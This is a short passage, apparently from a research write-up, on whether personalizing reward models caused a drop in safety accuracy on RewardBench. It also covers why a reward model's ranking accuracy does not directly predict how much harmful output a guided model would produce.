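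The experiment doesn't show that personalization itself caused the losses. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of comparisons can erode a model's other skills, and testing a copy fine-tuned on all users' choices together would show how much of the drop comes from this. Methods that freeze the shared reward functions and fit only a few weights can't erode skills this way, but they can still give too little weight to a function that distinguishes safe responses from harmful ones. As with multi-objective decoding, the remedy is to keep safety out of the rewards that users can adjust.

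RewardBench also measures only how well a reward model ranks existing responses. A 20% drop in accuracy on safety comparisons is a good reason to test the language model that the reward would guide, but we can't infer from it how much that model's harmful output would increase.
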